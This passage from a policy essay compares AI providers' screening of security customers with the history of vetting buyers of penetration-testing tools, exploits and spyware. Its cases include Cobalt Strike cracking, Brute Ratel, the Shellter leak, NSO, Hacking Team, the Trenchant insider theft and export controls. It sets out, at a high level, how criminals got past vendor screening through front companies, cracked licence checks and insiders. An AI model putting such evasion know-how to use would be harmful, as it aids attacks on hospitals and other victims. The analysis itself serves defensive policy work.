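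It would be a pity if accusations of marketing discouraged providers from publishing these reports, since a company that keeps quiet about misuse never faces such accusations. Providers could answer much of the criticism by keeping product advertisements out of the reports and letting the investigators approve the headlines.

### Why chosen cases can't show how common misuse is

OpenAI's collections had ten cases in June 2025 and eight in February 2026, and its October 2026 report had two. The count fell because the company changed how it published, so it isn't evidence of a steep fall in misuse. A week before the October report, OpenAI disclosed a single campaign to copy its models that involved more than 15,000 accounts, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Measured by number of accounts, misuse would seem to have risen sharply.

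Neither count measures how many people misuse the models. One operator can run thousands of accounts, and a case may involve one person or a whole company. Investigators also choose cases because they are unusual. If the hacking cases in September's report seem more autonomous than those of 2025, attackers may have changed, or Anthropic may have been looking for autonomous attacks because the first one got so much attention.

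The cases also leave out almost all attackers. Anthropic's study of banned hackers covered 832 accounts, while the hacking section of the September report names six groups. Readers can't tell from those six what a typical banned customer does, let alone an attacker Anthropic never caught.

Providers also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models at different stages. Two providers could therefore report the same attacker as two separate cases, and each could underestimate how much AI helped overall.

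### What a standard report would contain

To show how common misuse is, a provider has to publish denominators, the totals that its cases come from. It should publish them for each quarter or other fixed period, even if nothing interesting happened. The figures below are invented.

| Figure for the quarter | Example |
|---|---|
| Active accounts | 40 million |
| Accounts that a person reviewed for possible hacking | 20,000 |
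| Accounts banned for hacking | 4,000, run by about 900 operators |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 60 |
| Time from first harmful request to ban | Half within 3 days; slowest tenth over 20 days |
| Victims identified | 300 |
| Victims told within 24 hours | 210 |
| Operators found only through an outside tip | 110 |

These figures would show failures that can be missed in a report of selected cases. Ninety victims waited more than a day for a warning or never got one, and the provider would have missed about one operator in eight without outside help. The provider should also break down the bans by access tier, so that readers could see whether verified customers misuse the models less often than others.

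The provider still couldn't tell from its bans how many attackers it missed. To estimate that, it could examine a random sample of all the quarter's accounts, including those it later banned. Suppose reviewers check 100,000 accounts and find 20 that belong to attackers. That suggests about 8,000 among the 40 million, so the provider caught roughly half with its 4,000 bans. With only 20 attackers in the sample, the true total could easily be from 4,900 to 12,400, and the share caught from about 32% to 82%. The public would still learn far more from this wide range than from another six remarkable cases.

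The reviewers would miss some attackers whose requests look like a tester's. They also couldn't examine customers with zero data retention, so the provider should publish how many accounts the sample excluded. To intrude less on other customers, it could have software screen the sampled accounts first and let people read only the suspicious ones.

Companies already produce figures like these on other subjects. Meta estimates from random samples how often its users see posts that break its rules. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, so it can measure rare and sensitive behaviour. Anthropic publishes total numbers of banned accounts and appeals, but doesn't separate hacking from other violations. Reporting the hacking bans separately would be an easy start.

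Attackers could learn something from the figures, such as how long they can expect to last before a ban. Publishing the figures a few months late and leaving out the results of particular classifiers would reduce that risk. Providers might also be tempted to improve their numbers by changing who counts as an attacker or by banning more people on weak evidence. They should agree on definitions, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, and let an independent auditor check samples of both the banned accounts and those left open.

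## How makers of penetration-testing tools screened their buyers

AI providers have screened security customers for less than a year, which is too short to show how well screening works. Makers of penetration-testing tools have a much longer record. Some have checked their buyers since 2012, while others have let anyone download their software.

### Metasploit and the case for open tools

Metasploit is a free, open-source collection of exploits that anyone can get without being vetted. It includes Meterpreter, an agent for controlling a machine after breaking in. HD Moore, a security researcher, released Metasploit in 2003, and the security company Rapid7 has owned it since 2009.

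Supporters of open tools argue that defenders gain more from them than criminals do. A hospital can run a published exploit against its own server to see whether the server is vulnerable. Its IT staff probably couldn't have written the exploit themselves, but a skilled criminal could have. Security companies can also read the code and update their products to detect it.

Many criminals aren't that skilled, though, and even skilled ones like to save time. Bob Erdman of Fortra, which owns a rival commercial tool called Cobalt Strike, said that when criminals get hold of such tools, "the heavy lifting is being done by somebody else" (TechTarget's *Pursuing strategic partnerships to tackle Cobalt Strike abuse*). Gallagher reports in *The Phantom Menace* that the security company Sophos detected Meterpreter far more often than Cobalt Strike on its customers' computers in late 2022 and early 2023.

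These figures don't settle the argument. A detection means that a security product recognised the tool, which is easier when the code is public, and nobody counts the flaws that defenders fixed after trying a Metasploit exploit. The case for openness seems strong for exploits of flaws that already have a patch. It is weaker for tools designed mainly to hide from security software, because most hospitals need to install patches long before they need such a sophisticated test.

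### How Cobalt Strike reached criminals

Raphael Mudge made a graphical interface for Metasploit in 2010 and built Cobalt Strike two years later, according to Fortra's *Raphael Mudge*. Red teams buy Cobalt Strike to imitate an intruder who has already broken into a network. The operator installs a small program called Beacon on one machine and sends it commands from a server the operator controls. The operator can then explore the network, steal data and move to other machines. Fortra, which bought the product in 2020, writes that Cobalt Strike "aspires to differ little from the advanced threat malware it emulates".

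Fortra screens every order and trial request. It checks foreign applicants against US government lists of prohibited parties and considers whether the applicant has a plausible use for the software. The trial version is worse at avoiding detection, and the full version puts a customer identifier in the files it generates.

Mudge described a trial request that passed his company's identity check but raised doubts about plausible use. A detective in a small-town police department had sent it from a genuine government address. The company couldn't see why such a small department would need Cobalt Strike, so it refused. It then received a strangely written reply from "Minolta Copier", at an email address containing the model number of an office printer. The company concluded that somebody had hacked the department, and it phoned the department to warn it.

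Conti, then the most profitable ransomware group, got past the screening by having a legitimate company secretly buy a licence for it. Krebs on Security (2022) reported, based on leaked chats, that Conti spent months and $60,000 getting that one licence. About half the money apparently paid for the licence, and the rest went to the company. Screening had doubled the price, but the total was still only about 0.03% of the at least $180 million Conti took in 2021. Better checks on company documents wouldn't have helped, because the company was real.

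Most criminals avoided the screening by using cracked copies, in which somebody had disabled the licence check. According to Recorded Future, criminals cracked the trial version, which was available for immediate download at the time, and copies appeared on dark-web markets. By 2023 so many cracked copies were free that Gallagher thought only inexperienced criminals would pay for one.

In 2021 attackers used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike against Ireland's Health Service Executive. According to Microsoft, they took over more than 80% of its IT system and forced an organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Microsoft also linked ransomware families associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries, though some of those attacks may not have involved Cobalt Strike.

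### Court orders and takedowns

Fortra changed the software to block older cracking methods and sent copyright notices to sites where people shared copies. Erdman compared this to whack-a-mole, because closing two Telegram channels might lead to three new Twitter feeds.

Microsoft suggested targeting the criminals' servers instead. It joined Fortra and Health-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing centre, in a civil case based partly on copyright, since the criminals were altering and abusing both companies' code. Erdman said civil courts were much faster than criminal ones. Health-ISAC was there to show the judge that the copies were hurting people as well as costing Fortra licence fees.

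On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC to disrupt the criminals' infrastructure, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023). When the three organisations find a Cobalt Strike server, Fortra checks whether it belongs to a real customer. If it doesn't, they keep notifying the hosting company until the server goes offline, which cuts the criminals' connection to the computers they have infected. Health-ISAC's security chief, Errol Weiss, expected this to slow criminals down and make them trust each other less (Pallardy, in *Microsoft Teams Up to Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals*).

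Police in several countries ran a larger operation, Morpheus, from 24 to 28 June 2024. The UK's National Crime Agency, which led it, counted 690 malicious copies of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 (86%) were offline. The operation took more than two and a half years to prepare, but a criminal who lost a server could rent another and install the same cracked copy.

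### What fell by 80%

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years, and that it had seized more than 200 malicious domains. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* described this as a fall in use, but Erdman explained that the figure refers to the number of systems that Fortra and its partners can see on a given day.

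A daily count depends on how many servers criminals start and how long each one lasts. In the invented figures below, the count falls by 80% in both later cases.

| | New servers per day | Average life | Servers running on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crackdown | 20 | 35 days | 700 |
| Later, if criminals are just as active | 20 | 7 days | 140 |
| Later, if criminals are half as active | 10 | 14 days | 140 |

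Faster takedowns could therefore explain much of the fall. Fortra said the average time from detection to takedown had dropped to under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. Its announcement omits the earlier averages, the number of servers at the start and the number of new ones, so outsiders can't work out how much criminal activity declined. The count also misses any servers the partners can't find.

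Shortening a server's life still helps, because an intruder who loses the server after five days may not have reached the hospital's backups yet. But the remaining servers have become harder to remove. Most are now in a few countries or with a few hosting companies that act slowly or have enough state protection to ignore the notices.

### Brute Ratel and its false buyers

Chetan Nayak, a former red teamer, began selling Brute Ratel in December 2020. It does much the same job as Cobalt Strike but is designed more to evade security software. In May 2022 somebody uploaded a file containing it to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many security products, and all 56 products classified the file as harmless (Unit 42's *When Pentest Tools Go Brutal*).

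Nayak's company checked a buyer's business and work history, required a company email address and accepted payment only by bank transfer, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Brute Ratel*. Former Conti members responded by setting up fake American companies, the threat-intelligence executive Vitali Kremez told reporters. In another case, Nayak said a customer's disgruntled employee had leaked a licence (SC Media). He was able to revoke it because the software still needed a valid licence to run.

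Nayak lost that power in September 2022, when someone uploaded a complete copy of Brute Ratel to VirusTotal and a Russian-speaking group called Molecules then removed the licence check. BushidoToken (2022), in *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground*, found the cracked version on several of the busiest crime forums. Nayak accused MDSec, a British competitor, of the leak. BushidoToken called the accusation disproven, and nobody has established who uploaded the file.

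In the following six months, Gallagher found fewer than 20 separate detections of Brute Ratel at Sophos's customers, leaving out tests, compared with thousands of Cobalt Strike. Many people had expected far more. The leak may have helped defenders, since security companies could finally take the software apart and learn to recognise it. Criminals also complained about its interface and already had free copies of Cobalt Strike. Sellers on criminal markets were asking $4,000 for a recent version of Brute Ratel, $1,000 more than Nayak charged, so some criminals were apparently prepared to pay extra to avoid his checks.

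MDSec has stricter rules for its own tool, Nighthawk. According to MDSec's *Nighthawk*, the company asks who ultimately owns the buyer, sells only to certain countries and requires at least three licences per customer. It offers no trial downloads, because trial copies of other tools have leaked, but serious applicants can try Nighthawk in a laboratory that MDSec hosts. MDSec said it had seen no abuse, which is encouraging but hard for anyone else to check. The three-licence minimum also shuts out freelancers and the smallest firms, including honest ones.

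### Shellter and the two-week dispute

Shellter hides a program inside a legitimate one so that security software doesn't recognise it. Its makers vet their customers and said this vetting had prevented any leak of the paid version from February 2023 until 2025. They released Shellter Elite 11.0 on 16 April 2025. By the end of that month criminals were using it to hide malware that steals passwords and other data, and they spread some of this malware through YouTube videos about cheating in games.

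Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER* traced the abuse to what was probably a single copy, because five samples from different criminal campaigns had exactly the same licence expiry time, in April 2026. The makers later confirmed that a company they had approved, which had recently bought licences, had leaked its copy.

Elastic published its findings on 2 July without first telling Shellter's makers. They called this "reckless and unprofessional" and complained that Elastic had known for months. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Team Tool Developer Shellter Admits ‘Misuse’ by Adversaries*, only an unrelated delay had stopped them from sending the same customer a new version that was even better at avoiding detection.

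Elastic replied that it first noticed suspicious activity on 18 June and published within two weeks of identifying Shellter. It told CSO Online, for the article *Discovery of compromised Shellter security tool raises disclosure debate*, that the malware files dated from April but that it had obtained them in June. The charge that Elastic had withheld the information for months therefore looks like a misunderstanding. Robert Beggs, who runs an incident-response company and uses Shellter, told CSO that Elastic had no duty to warn a company whose product is designed to defeat Elastic's.

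Beggs is right that Elastic's customers needed protection quickly, but a private message needn't have delayed it. Shellter's makers confirmed which customer was responsible from samples that Elastic gave them, so an earlier message could have stopped the next delivery. Elastic had reason to be careful, because a company that sells evasion tools could use an early look at Elastic's detection methods to get round them. But Elastic could have sent the samples without revealing its methods. By 10 July the makers had softened their complaint and said they didn't object to publication, only to hearing about it so late (The Hacker News, 2025).

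The case for telling the seller about misuse is stronger with a hosted model, because an AI provider that gets a good tip can close the attacker's account the same day. Shellter's makers could do little about the leaked copy except withhold updates.

### Whether criminals changed tools

A fall in criminals' use of one tool may not mean fewer attacks if they switch to another. In 2022, analysts at MS-ISAC, the information-sharing centre for state and local governments, thought attackers were moving from Cobalt Strike to Brute Ratel. Sophos's figures for the next few months suggest that few did, presumably because cracked copies of Cobalt Strike still worked well.

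The crackdown gave criminals more reason to switch tools. Erdman told TechTarget that as Fortra reduced abuse of Cobalt Strike, it was seeing similar tools more often, including open-source ones. He also expected criminals to use other control software more, according to ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow*. He gave no figures, but he had little to gain from a claim that makes Fortra's success look smaller.

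The best-documented alternative is Sliver, a free tool for red teams. Sophos was already detecting it about as often as Cobalt Strike by spring 2023, only weeks after the court order, so the crackdown can't explain most of the growth in Sliver's use by then. In a ransomware attack that November, the intruders put both tools on the first computer they entered (The DFIR Report's *Nitrogen Campaign Drops Sliver and Ends With BlackCat Ransomware*). Criminals who work like that have added a second tool rather than replaced the first, and they may keep their access if one of the servers is taken down.

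Some criminals have probably switched to other tools, but nobody seems to know how many. Even those who switch lose time learning the new tool, and security products may recognise it more easily. It would be useful to compare the number of successful break-ins with all such tools before and after 2023, but the count of Cobalt Strike servers doesn't allow that.

### A copied program and a hosted model

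A company that sells a program has to prevent every leak, because one cracked copy can supply any number of criminals for years. If it has 3,000 customers and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the program in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 95%. Expiry dates like Shellter's help only until somebody removes the licence check.

With a hosted model, each failure is smaller and shorter. At the same failure rate, about three of 3,000 verified customers' accounts would end up in the wrong hands each year, and the provider could close each one. If the provider takes three weeks to notice, then on most days no such account will be open. Screening that is too weak for a program may therefore be good enough for a hosted model, if somebody is watching the accounts.

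No AI provider can screen all its public users the way Fortra screens buyers. Spending an hour on each of 3,000 buyers takes about two full-time employees, while an hour on each of 40 million accounts would take about 22,000. At the same 0.1% failure rate, those 40 million accounts would include 40,000 bad ones a year. The toolmakers' experience is a good guide to who will get through in the top access tiers, which admit far fewer customers. Providers should expect rich criminal groups with a front company or a paid accomplice, and honest customers with one dishonest employee.

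A provider has a better chance of catching these people after approval than Fortra did. Fortra had to search the internet for servers and work out whose they were. If a real company bought model access for a group like Conti, the provider would have the company's requests, unless it had agreed not to keep them. MDSec moved its trials onto its own machines to get some of the same control.

AI providers get less help from outsiders, however. Once Brute Ratel leaked, any security company could study it and block it everywhere. Outsiders can't take apart a hosted model, and it may write completely different code for each attacker. Much of the evidence that would link those attacks is in the provider's own records.

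The provider would lose these advantages if thieves copied the model, just as it does when it releases an open-weight model. It might then be worse off than Fortra, because a criminal can run a stolen model on a private machine that nobody else can see. A Cobalt Strike server has to be reachable by the computers it controls, so investigators can often find it and ask the hosting company to shut it down.

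## Sales of exploits and spyware to approved buyers

Sellers of exploits and spyware often promise to sell only to governments they have approved, a narrower promise than the makers of testing tools make. A company with a few dozen customers can spend months checking each one, so if vetting alone could prevent misuse, it should work here.

### How exploits are sold

A researcher who finds a flaw in the iPhone can write an exploit for it and sell the exploit to a broker. The broker tests it and sells it to an intelligence agency, a police force or a spyware company. A spyware company builds the exploit into a product for its own government customers. SecurityWeek explains that brokers typically don't tell the software's maker about the flaw. If the maker found out, it would fix the flaw, and the exploit would stop working on updated phones.

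Exploit sellers often get part of their money later. One contract with a Russian broker, for an exploit stolen from an American company, promised an initial $300,000 and two later payments of $100,000 each. Such a contract gives the seller a reason to hope nobody fixes the flaw.

Software makers buy the same kind of discovery through bug-bounty programmes so they can fix the flaws. The table compares the highest public offers for ways to break into a phone. Apple's figure comes from a discussion under Schneier (2025), *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*, Crowdfense's from ForkLog, and the other two from SecurityWeek.

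| Buyer | Highest public offer | What happens to the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's bounty programme | $2 million | Apple repairs it |
| Zerodium, a US broker | $2.5 million | Stays open for customers to use |
| Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates | $7 million | Stays open for customers to use |
| Operation Zero, a Russian broker | $20 million | Stays open for customers to use |

These offers are partly advertising. The contracts revealed in the stolen-exploits case were much smaller, from about $240,000 for the first to $2 million for the largest known. Flaws in the equipment that connects a company's network to the internet also fetch much less than phone flaws, according to TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*. Even so, a researcher who takes a top iPhone exploit to Apple instead of Crowdfense may be giving up $5 million. Many do so anyway because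 they want the flaw fixed, want public credit, or don't want to wonder who is using their work.

A researcher who doesn't know any government buyers will probably need a middleman. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studies this market, told Lawfare that the researcher may have no idea who the final user is, because one middleman can resell the exploit to another. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* points out that the public knows little about these middlemen because their deals are private. A promise to sell only to approved buyers may therefore cover just the first sale.

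### Hacking Team's leaked records

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold software that let police and spies read a suspect's messages and switch on the microphone in the suspect's device. Its published policy was to sell only to government agencies and to refuse countries blacklisted by the United States, the EU, the UN, NATO or ASEAN. An outside panel was supposed to review possible sales for human-rights risks. The company also promised to stop supporting any customer that abused the software.

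In July 2015 a hacker known as Phineas Fisher published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's files. They included an invoice to Sudan for €960,000, which *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) lists among the best-documented prices in the trade. Sudan was under a UN arms embargo over Darfur. Hacking Team had told UN investigators that it had no current business there, and an internal customer list marked Sudan as "not officially supported". The company said the sale had been legal because no rule at the time treated such software as a weapon.

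Outsiders had found signs of abuse well before the leak. In February 2014 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked the software to attacks on Ethiopian journalists working in the United States. Hacking Team suspended the Ethiopian customer only after a second Citizen Lab report in March 2015, and the leaked emails show that the company soon began discussing a new contract. It could have investigated and cut off the customer a year earlier, but would have lost the income.

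The leak itself caused harm by exposing exploits for unpatched flaws in Flash, a program then installed in most browsers. Criminals were using one of the exploits within days.

### What NSO could see

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without the owner touching anything. NSO says it sells only to government agencies that fight terrorism and serious crime, and Israel's defence ministry must license each export. In a 2021 transparency report, NSO described a human-rights review of every customer and said it had cut off five since 2016. It also said it couldn't see whom its customers targeted, though customers had to hand over their records if NSO opened an investigation.

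Many known targets were neither terrorists nor criminals. Between June 2020 and November 2021, somebody used Pegasus at least 226 times against staff of El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents them. The attacks grew more frequent just before El Faro published major investigations, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*. The journalists asked a US court to make NSO name the customer. On 30 September 2026 a judge in California dismissed their case because they hadn't shown it belonged there.

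NSO's own checks sometimes worked. In 2020 it learned that a customer might be spying on Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, and on her lawyers, and it had someone warn them. A British court later found that the ruler's agents were responsible, and NSO ended the contract. But Citizen Lab, journalists, and the companies whose products Pegasus attacked exposed most of the known cases of misuse.

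WhatsApp was one of those companies. In May 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices, and WhatsApp sued that October. NSO argued that it had only followed its customers' directions and shared the immunity of the governments it served. The courts rejected both arguments at an early stage, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group lawsuit re hacking WhatsApp users*.

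Later evidence weakened the first argument further, because NSO could hardly rely on the toolmaker's defence when it was running much of the attack itself. According to court filings unsealed in 2024, a customer did little more than enter a phone number, and NSO's system did the rest. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a similar California law and WhatsApp's terms of service. She found that an NSO server had sent messages through WhatsApp's Californian servers 43 times in May 2019, according to *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026).

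A jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its losses and $167.3 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the losses, or about $4 million, and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users. NSO has appealed the liability finding, the ban and the damages (Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026)). NSO, which the US government had blacklisted, also asked the court to pause the ban, arguing that the ban would stop that government from using its products (CyberScoop).

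In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the ban. An investigator at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, declared that 23 new accounts had technical signatures he associated with NSO's testing, but WhatsApp wouldn't disclose exactly how he had recognised them. On 16 October Hamilton refused the request. She ruled that WhatsApp hadn't proved a breach by "clear and convincing evidence", but she didn't find that NSO had obeyed the ban. She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail, as quoted by Smalley (2026) in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*.

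Natalia Krapiva of the digital-rights group Access Now objected that exposing WhatsApp's methods would help NSO and other attackers avoid detection. She is right about the danger, and Apple dropped its case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. But a court can't punish a company on evidence it has no way to test. A neutral expert who examined the full evidence in private might have satisfied both sides. AI providers would probably face the same problem if they took a banned customer to court, since they also keep their detection methods secret.

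### The executive who sold his employer's exploits

Trenchant, part of the US defence contractor L3Harris, sells exploits and other hacking tools only to the US government and its close allies. Peter Williams, who became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024, broke this rule by stealing eight components and selling them to Operation Zero. Nobody has shown that the company itself broke the rule.

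Williams was the kind of person vetting tends to approve. He had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the NSA, and Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million during the years he was stealing from it. The company kept its sensitive code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams was allowed to use that network and carried the code out on a portable drive. From April 2022 he signed contracts as "John Taylor" that promised him more than $4 million in total. Zetter writes in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* that it is unclear whether the buyer knew who he was.

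In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had one of its components. It opened an inquiry and had Williams supervise the investigator. The inquiry found no break-in, and the company later fired one of Williams's subordinates, who denies stealing anything. Williams kept selling, and in June 2025 he agreed to sell another exploit for $500,000, days before meeting FBI agents about the theft. He confessed when the agents later confronted him with the evidence.

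In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The court later ordered him to pay Trenchant and its parent $10 million, though prosecutors had wanted $35 million (Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*). His lawyer argued that Williams had sold only the tools he thought least likely to cause harm. Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices (Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). Williams had little control over where the tools went. He discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, and he then sold the Russians at least one more tool.

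Coruna, a set of 23 iPhone exploits, spread even further. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) reports that a surveillance company's customer was using parts of it in February 2025. By that summer a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against Ukrainians, and by the end of the year criminals in China were using it to steal cryptocurrency. Google doesn't know how it changed hands. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. That doesn't prove Williams sold it, and the authorities haven't accused Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing.

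### Export controls that caught defenders

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 states on which weapons and dual-use goods each will subject to export controls. In December 2013 they added "intrusion software", meaning software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. To meet the definition, the software must also either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path so that it follows outside instructions.

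Spyware fits this definition, but so do many exploits that researchers write to demonstrate a flaw. The states tried to avoid this problem by leaving the intrusion software itself off the list. They controlled the systems that create, deliver or communicate with it, and the technology for developing it. The control on technology alarmed researchers, because a good vulnerability report explains how to exploit the flaw, and that explanation might count as technology for developing an exploit.

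In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules that would have required a licence to export hacking tools and related technology to any country except Canada. A researcher in Texas might have needed one before telling a German company about a flaw in its product. Companies feared they would need licences to discuss flaws with their own foreign staff, and Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and withdrew the plan.

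Wassenaar's members amended the list in December 2017 to exempt the exchange of technology for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. They also narrowed the control that had covered software that communicates with intrusion software, so that it covers only software that commands it. The US rules took effect in March 2022 with a broad exception for security work. The exception doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a system without its owner's permission. It also excludes many government buyers in countries the United States has concerns about.

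The controls at least gave governments a way to stop sales. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, so the company had to seek approval for individual sales outside the EU. But a licence also lets a seller claim official approval. Israel follows Wassenaar's control lists without being a member, and its defence ministry licensed Pegasus for sale to countries that used it on journalists. *A Primer on the Proliferation of Offensive Cyber Capabilities* (Atlantic Council, 2021) described efforts to stop the spread of such tools as a failure.

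### Blacklists and sanctions

The Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List in November 2021. American companies have since needed a licence to supply NSO with US technology, and the department normally refuses to grant one. The listing made it harder for NSO to do business but didn't bar Americans from investing in it. By late 2025 NSO had confirmed American investment and chosen a former US ambassador to Israel as executive chairman.

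On 24 February 2026 the Treasury froze any US property of the Russian exploit broker Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and banned Americans from dealing with them. The same day, the State Department penalised them under a trade-secret theft law it had never used before (Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*). The Treasury also sanctioned a suspected member of Trickbot, a gang whose ransomware had hit American hospitals, for helping Zelenyuk. This connection suggests that a broker who sells to governments can easily end up close to ordinary criminals.

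An American AI provider has to refuse sanctioned customers too. Checking names against a sanctions list is easy and worth doing, but it won't catch someone who signs up under a false name.

### Whether a government keeps or discloses a flaw

Governments regulate the sale of software flaws, but they also find and buy flaws themselves. When a US agency learns of a zero-day, a group of agencies is supposed to decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for spying and police work. The White House published the rules for this Vulnerabilities Equities Process in November 2017. The rules favour disclosure unless there is an overriding reason to withhold the flaw, and the agencies must review any withheld flaw every year. They consider how widely used the product is, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful the flaw is for intelligence.

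Outsiders sometimes find the same flaws that a government keeps secret. RAND researchers estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days each year, while a Harvard study that year put the figure at 15% or more. If RAND's rate stayed constant, outsiders would find about 25% of the flaws a government keeps for five years. At Harvard's 15%, they would find about 56%. Both studies predate models that can search code for flaws. Such models probably make rediscovery more likely, which would weaken the case for keeping a flaw secret.

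Governments can also lose the exploits they keep. The NSA had used one Windows flaw for years before a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained its exploit and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May the WannaCry ransomware used the flaw to disrupt about a third of the NHS trusts in England.

The process exempts flaws covered by agreements with private or foreign partners, which leaves a large gap. In 2016 the FBI paid to get into the iPhone of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino, then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details. Azimuth, an Australian company that later became part of Trenchant, reportedly made the sale for $900,000. A government can avoid the review by buying the use of an exploit without learning how it works.

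The US government disclosed 39 zero-days in 2023, according to its first public report on the subject, but it didn't publish how many it kept secret. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours of learning about them, which gives its government early knowledge of those flaws. China has also been drawing the wider zero-day market towards its own needs since 2016, according to *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025).

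### The Pall Mall code

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to limit the misuse of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 states backed a code of practice for governments. Under the code, governments should regulate the companies in their jurisdiction, buy only from responsible sellers, put their own use of hacking tools under independent oversight, and support victims. The code also calls for protecting legitimate security research, so its drafters seem to have learned from the 2015 dispute.

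The code is voluntary and has no penalties. A state that joins promises to restrain its suppliers and its own police and spies, who may be those suppliers' best customers. The code could still matter if members stopped buying from companies with a record of abuse, because a seller may care more about losing a British or French contract than about a critical report. Google, which takes part in the process, presents it as a way to build international norms, which usually take years to change what governments buy.

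### What carries over to AI providers

Hacking Team and NSO both reserved the right to cut off abusive customers, but they relied heavily on outsiders to find the abuse. NSO also had to ask suspected customers for their own records. An AI provider that approves a customer to write exploits should regularly inspect a sample of that customer's work, even if no one complains. It should also have a well-publicised way for victims and researchers to report misuse. Someone outside the sales department should decide how to respond, because sales staff are likely to be most lenient with the largest customers.

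Insiders are as dangerous for a provider as they were for Trenchant. NSO also faced this problem in 2018, when Israeli prosecutors charged a former employee with stealing Pegasus code and trying to sell it for $50 million. Some of a provider's employees can loosen the safeguards applied to a customer, and others can read lists of unpatched flaws or access the model itself. No employee should be able to grant the highest level of access or copy such a list alone. If something leaks, the investigators should report to someone who never had access to it.

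A government customer can change after a provider approves it. Poland's anti-corruption agency used Pegasus against an opposition politician during the 2019 election campaign. After the opposition won in 2023, the new government disclosed that Polish agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people since 2017. That change of government exposed the abuse, but an election or a coup can also put an agency that has followed the rules under people who want to spy on their critics. Approval for a government agency should therefore expire after about a year, or sooner if the agency gets new powers or loses its independent oversight.

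The 2017 Wassenaar amendments exempted particular activities, so researchers could report a flaw without first having to qualify as trusted people. An AI provider could avoid blocking defenders in the same way, by having its classifiers allow vulnerability reports and incident response for everyone. That would have helped Hugging Face's staff in July more than an application process.

### What doesn't carry over

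Spyware is much easier to judge than an AI model. The people whose phones Pegasus takes over have not agreed to it, so a seller that refuses a doubtful customer does not deprive a hospital of security testing. An AI provider that refused as readily would mostly turn away honest testers.

An AI provider also earns nothing from leaving flaws unpatched. It can report the flaws its model finds and keep selling the model to the same customers, whereas a broker that reported the flaws behind its exploits would make those exploits worthless. A broker cannot recall an exploit after delivering it, just as Fortra cannot recall a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike. NSO had more control because Pegasus depended on its servers, so its failures are harder to excuse.

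The owner's consent is a good test for security work, but it can't apply when police or spies want a model to help them break into a suspect's phone. A provider that accepts such work needs evidence of legal authority, such as a warrant from a court independent of the agency. It would also have to judge whether the court is independent. NSO and Hacking Team had far more time to make that judgment and often got it wrong. Until a provider can do better, it has a strong reason to limit government customers to defending their own systems and testing those whose owners agree.
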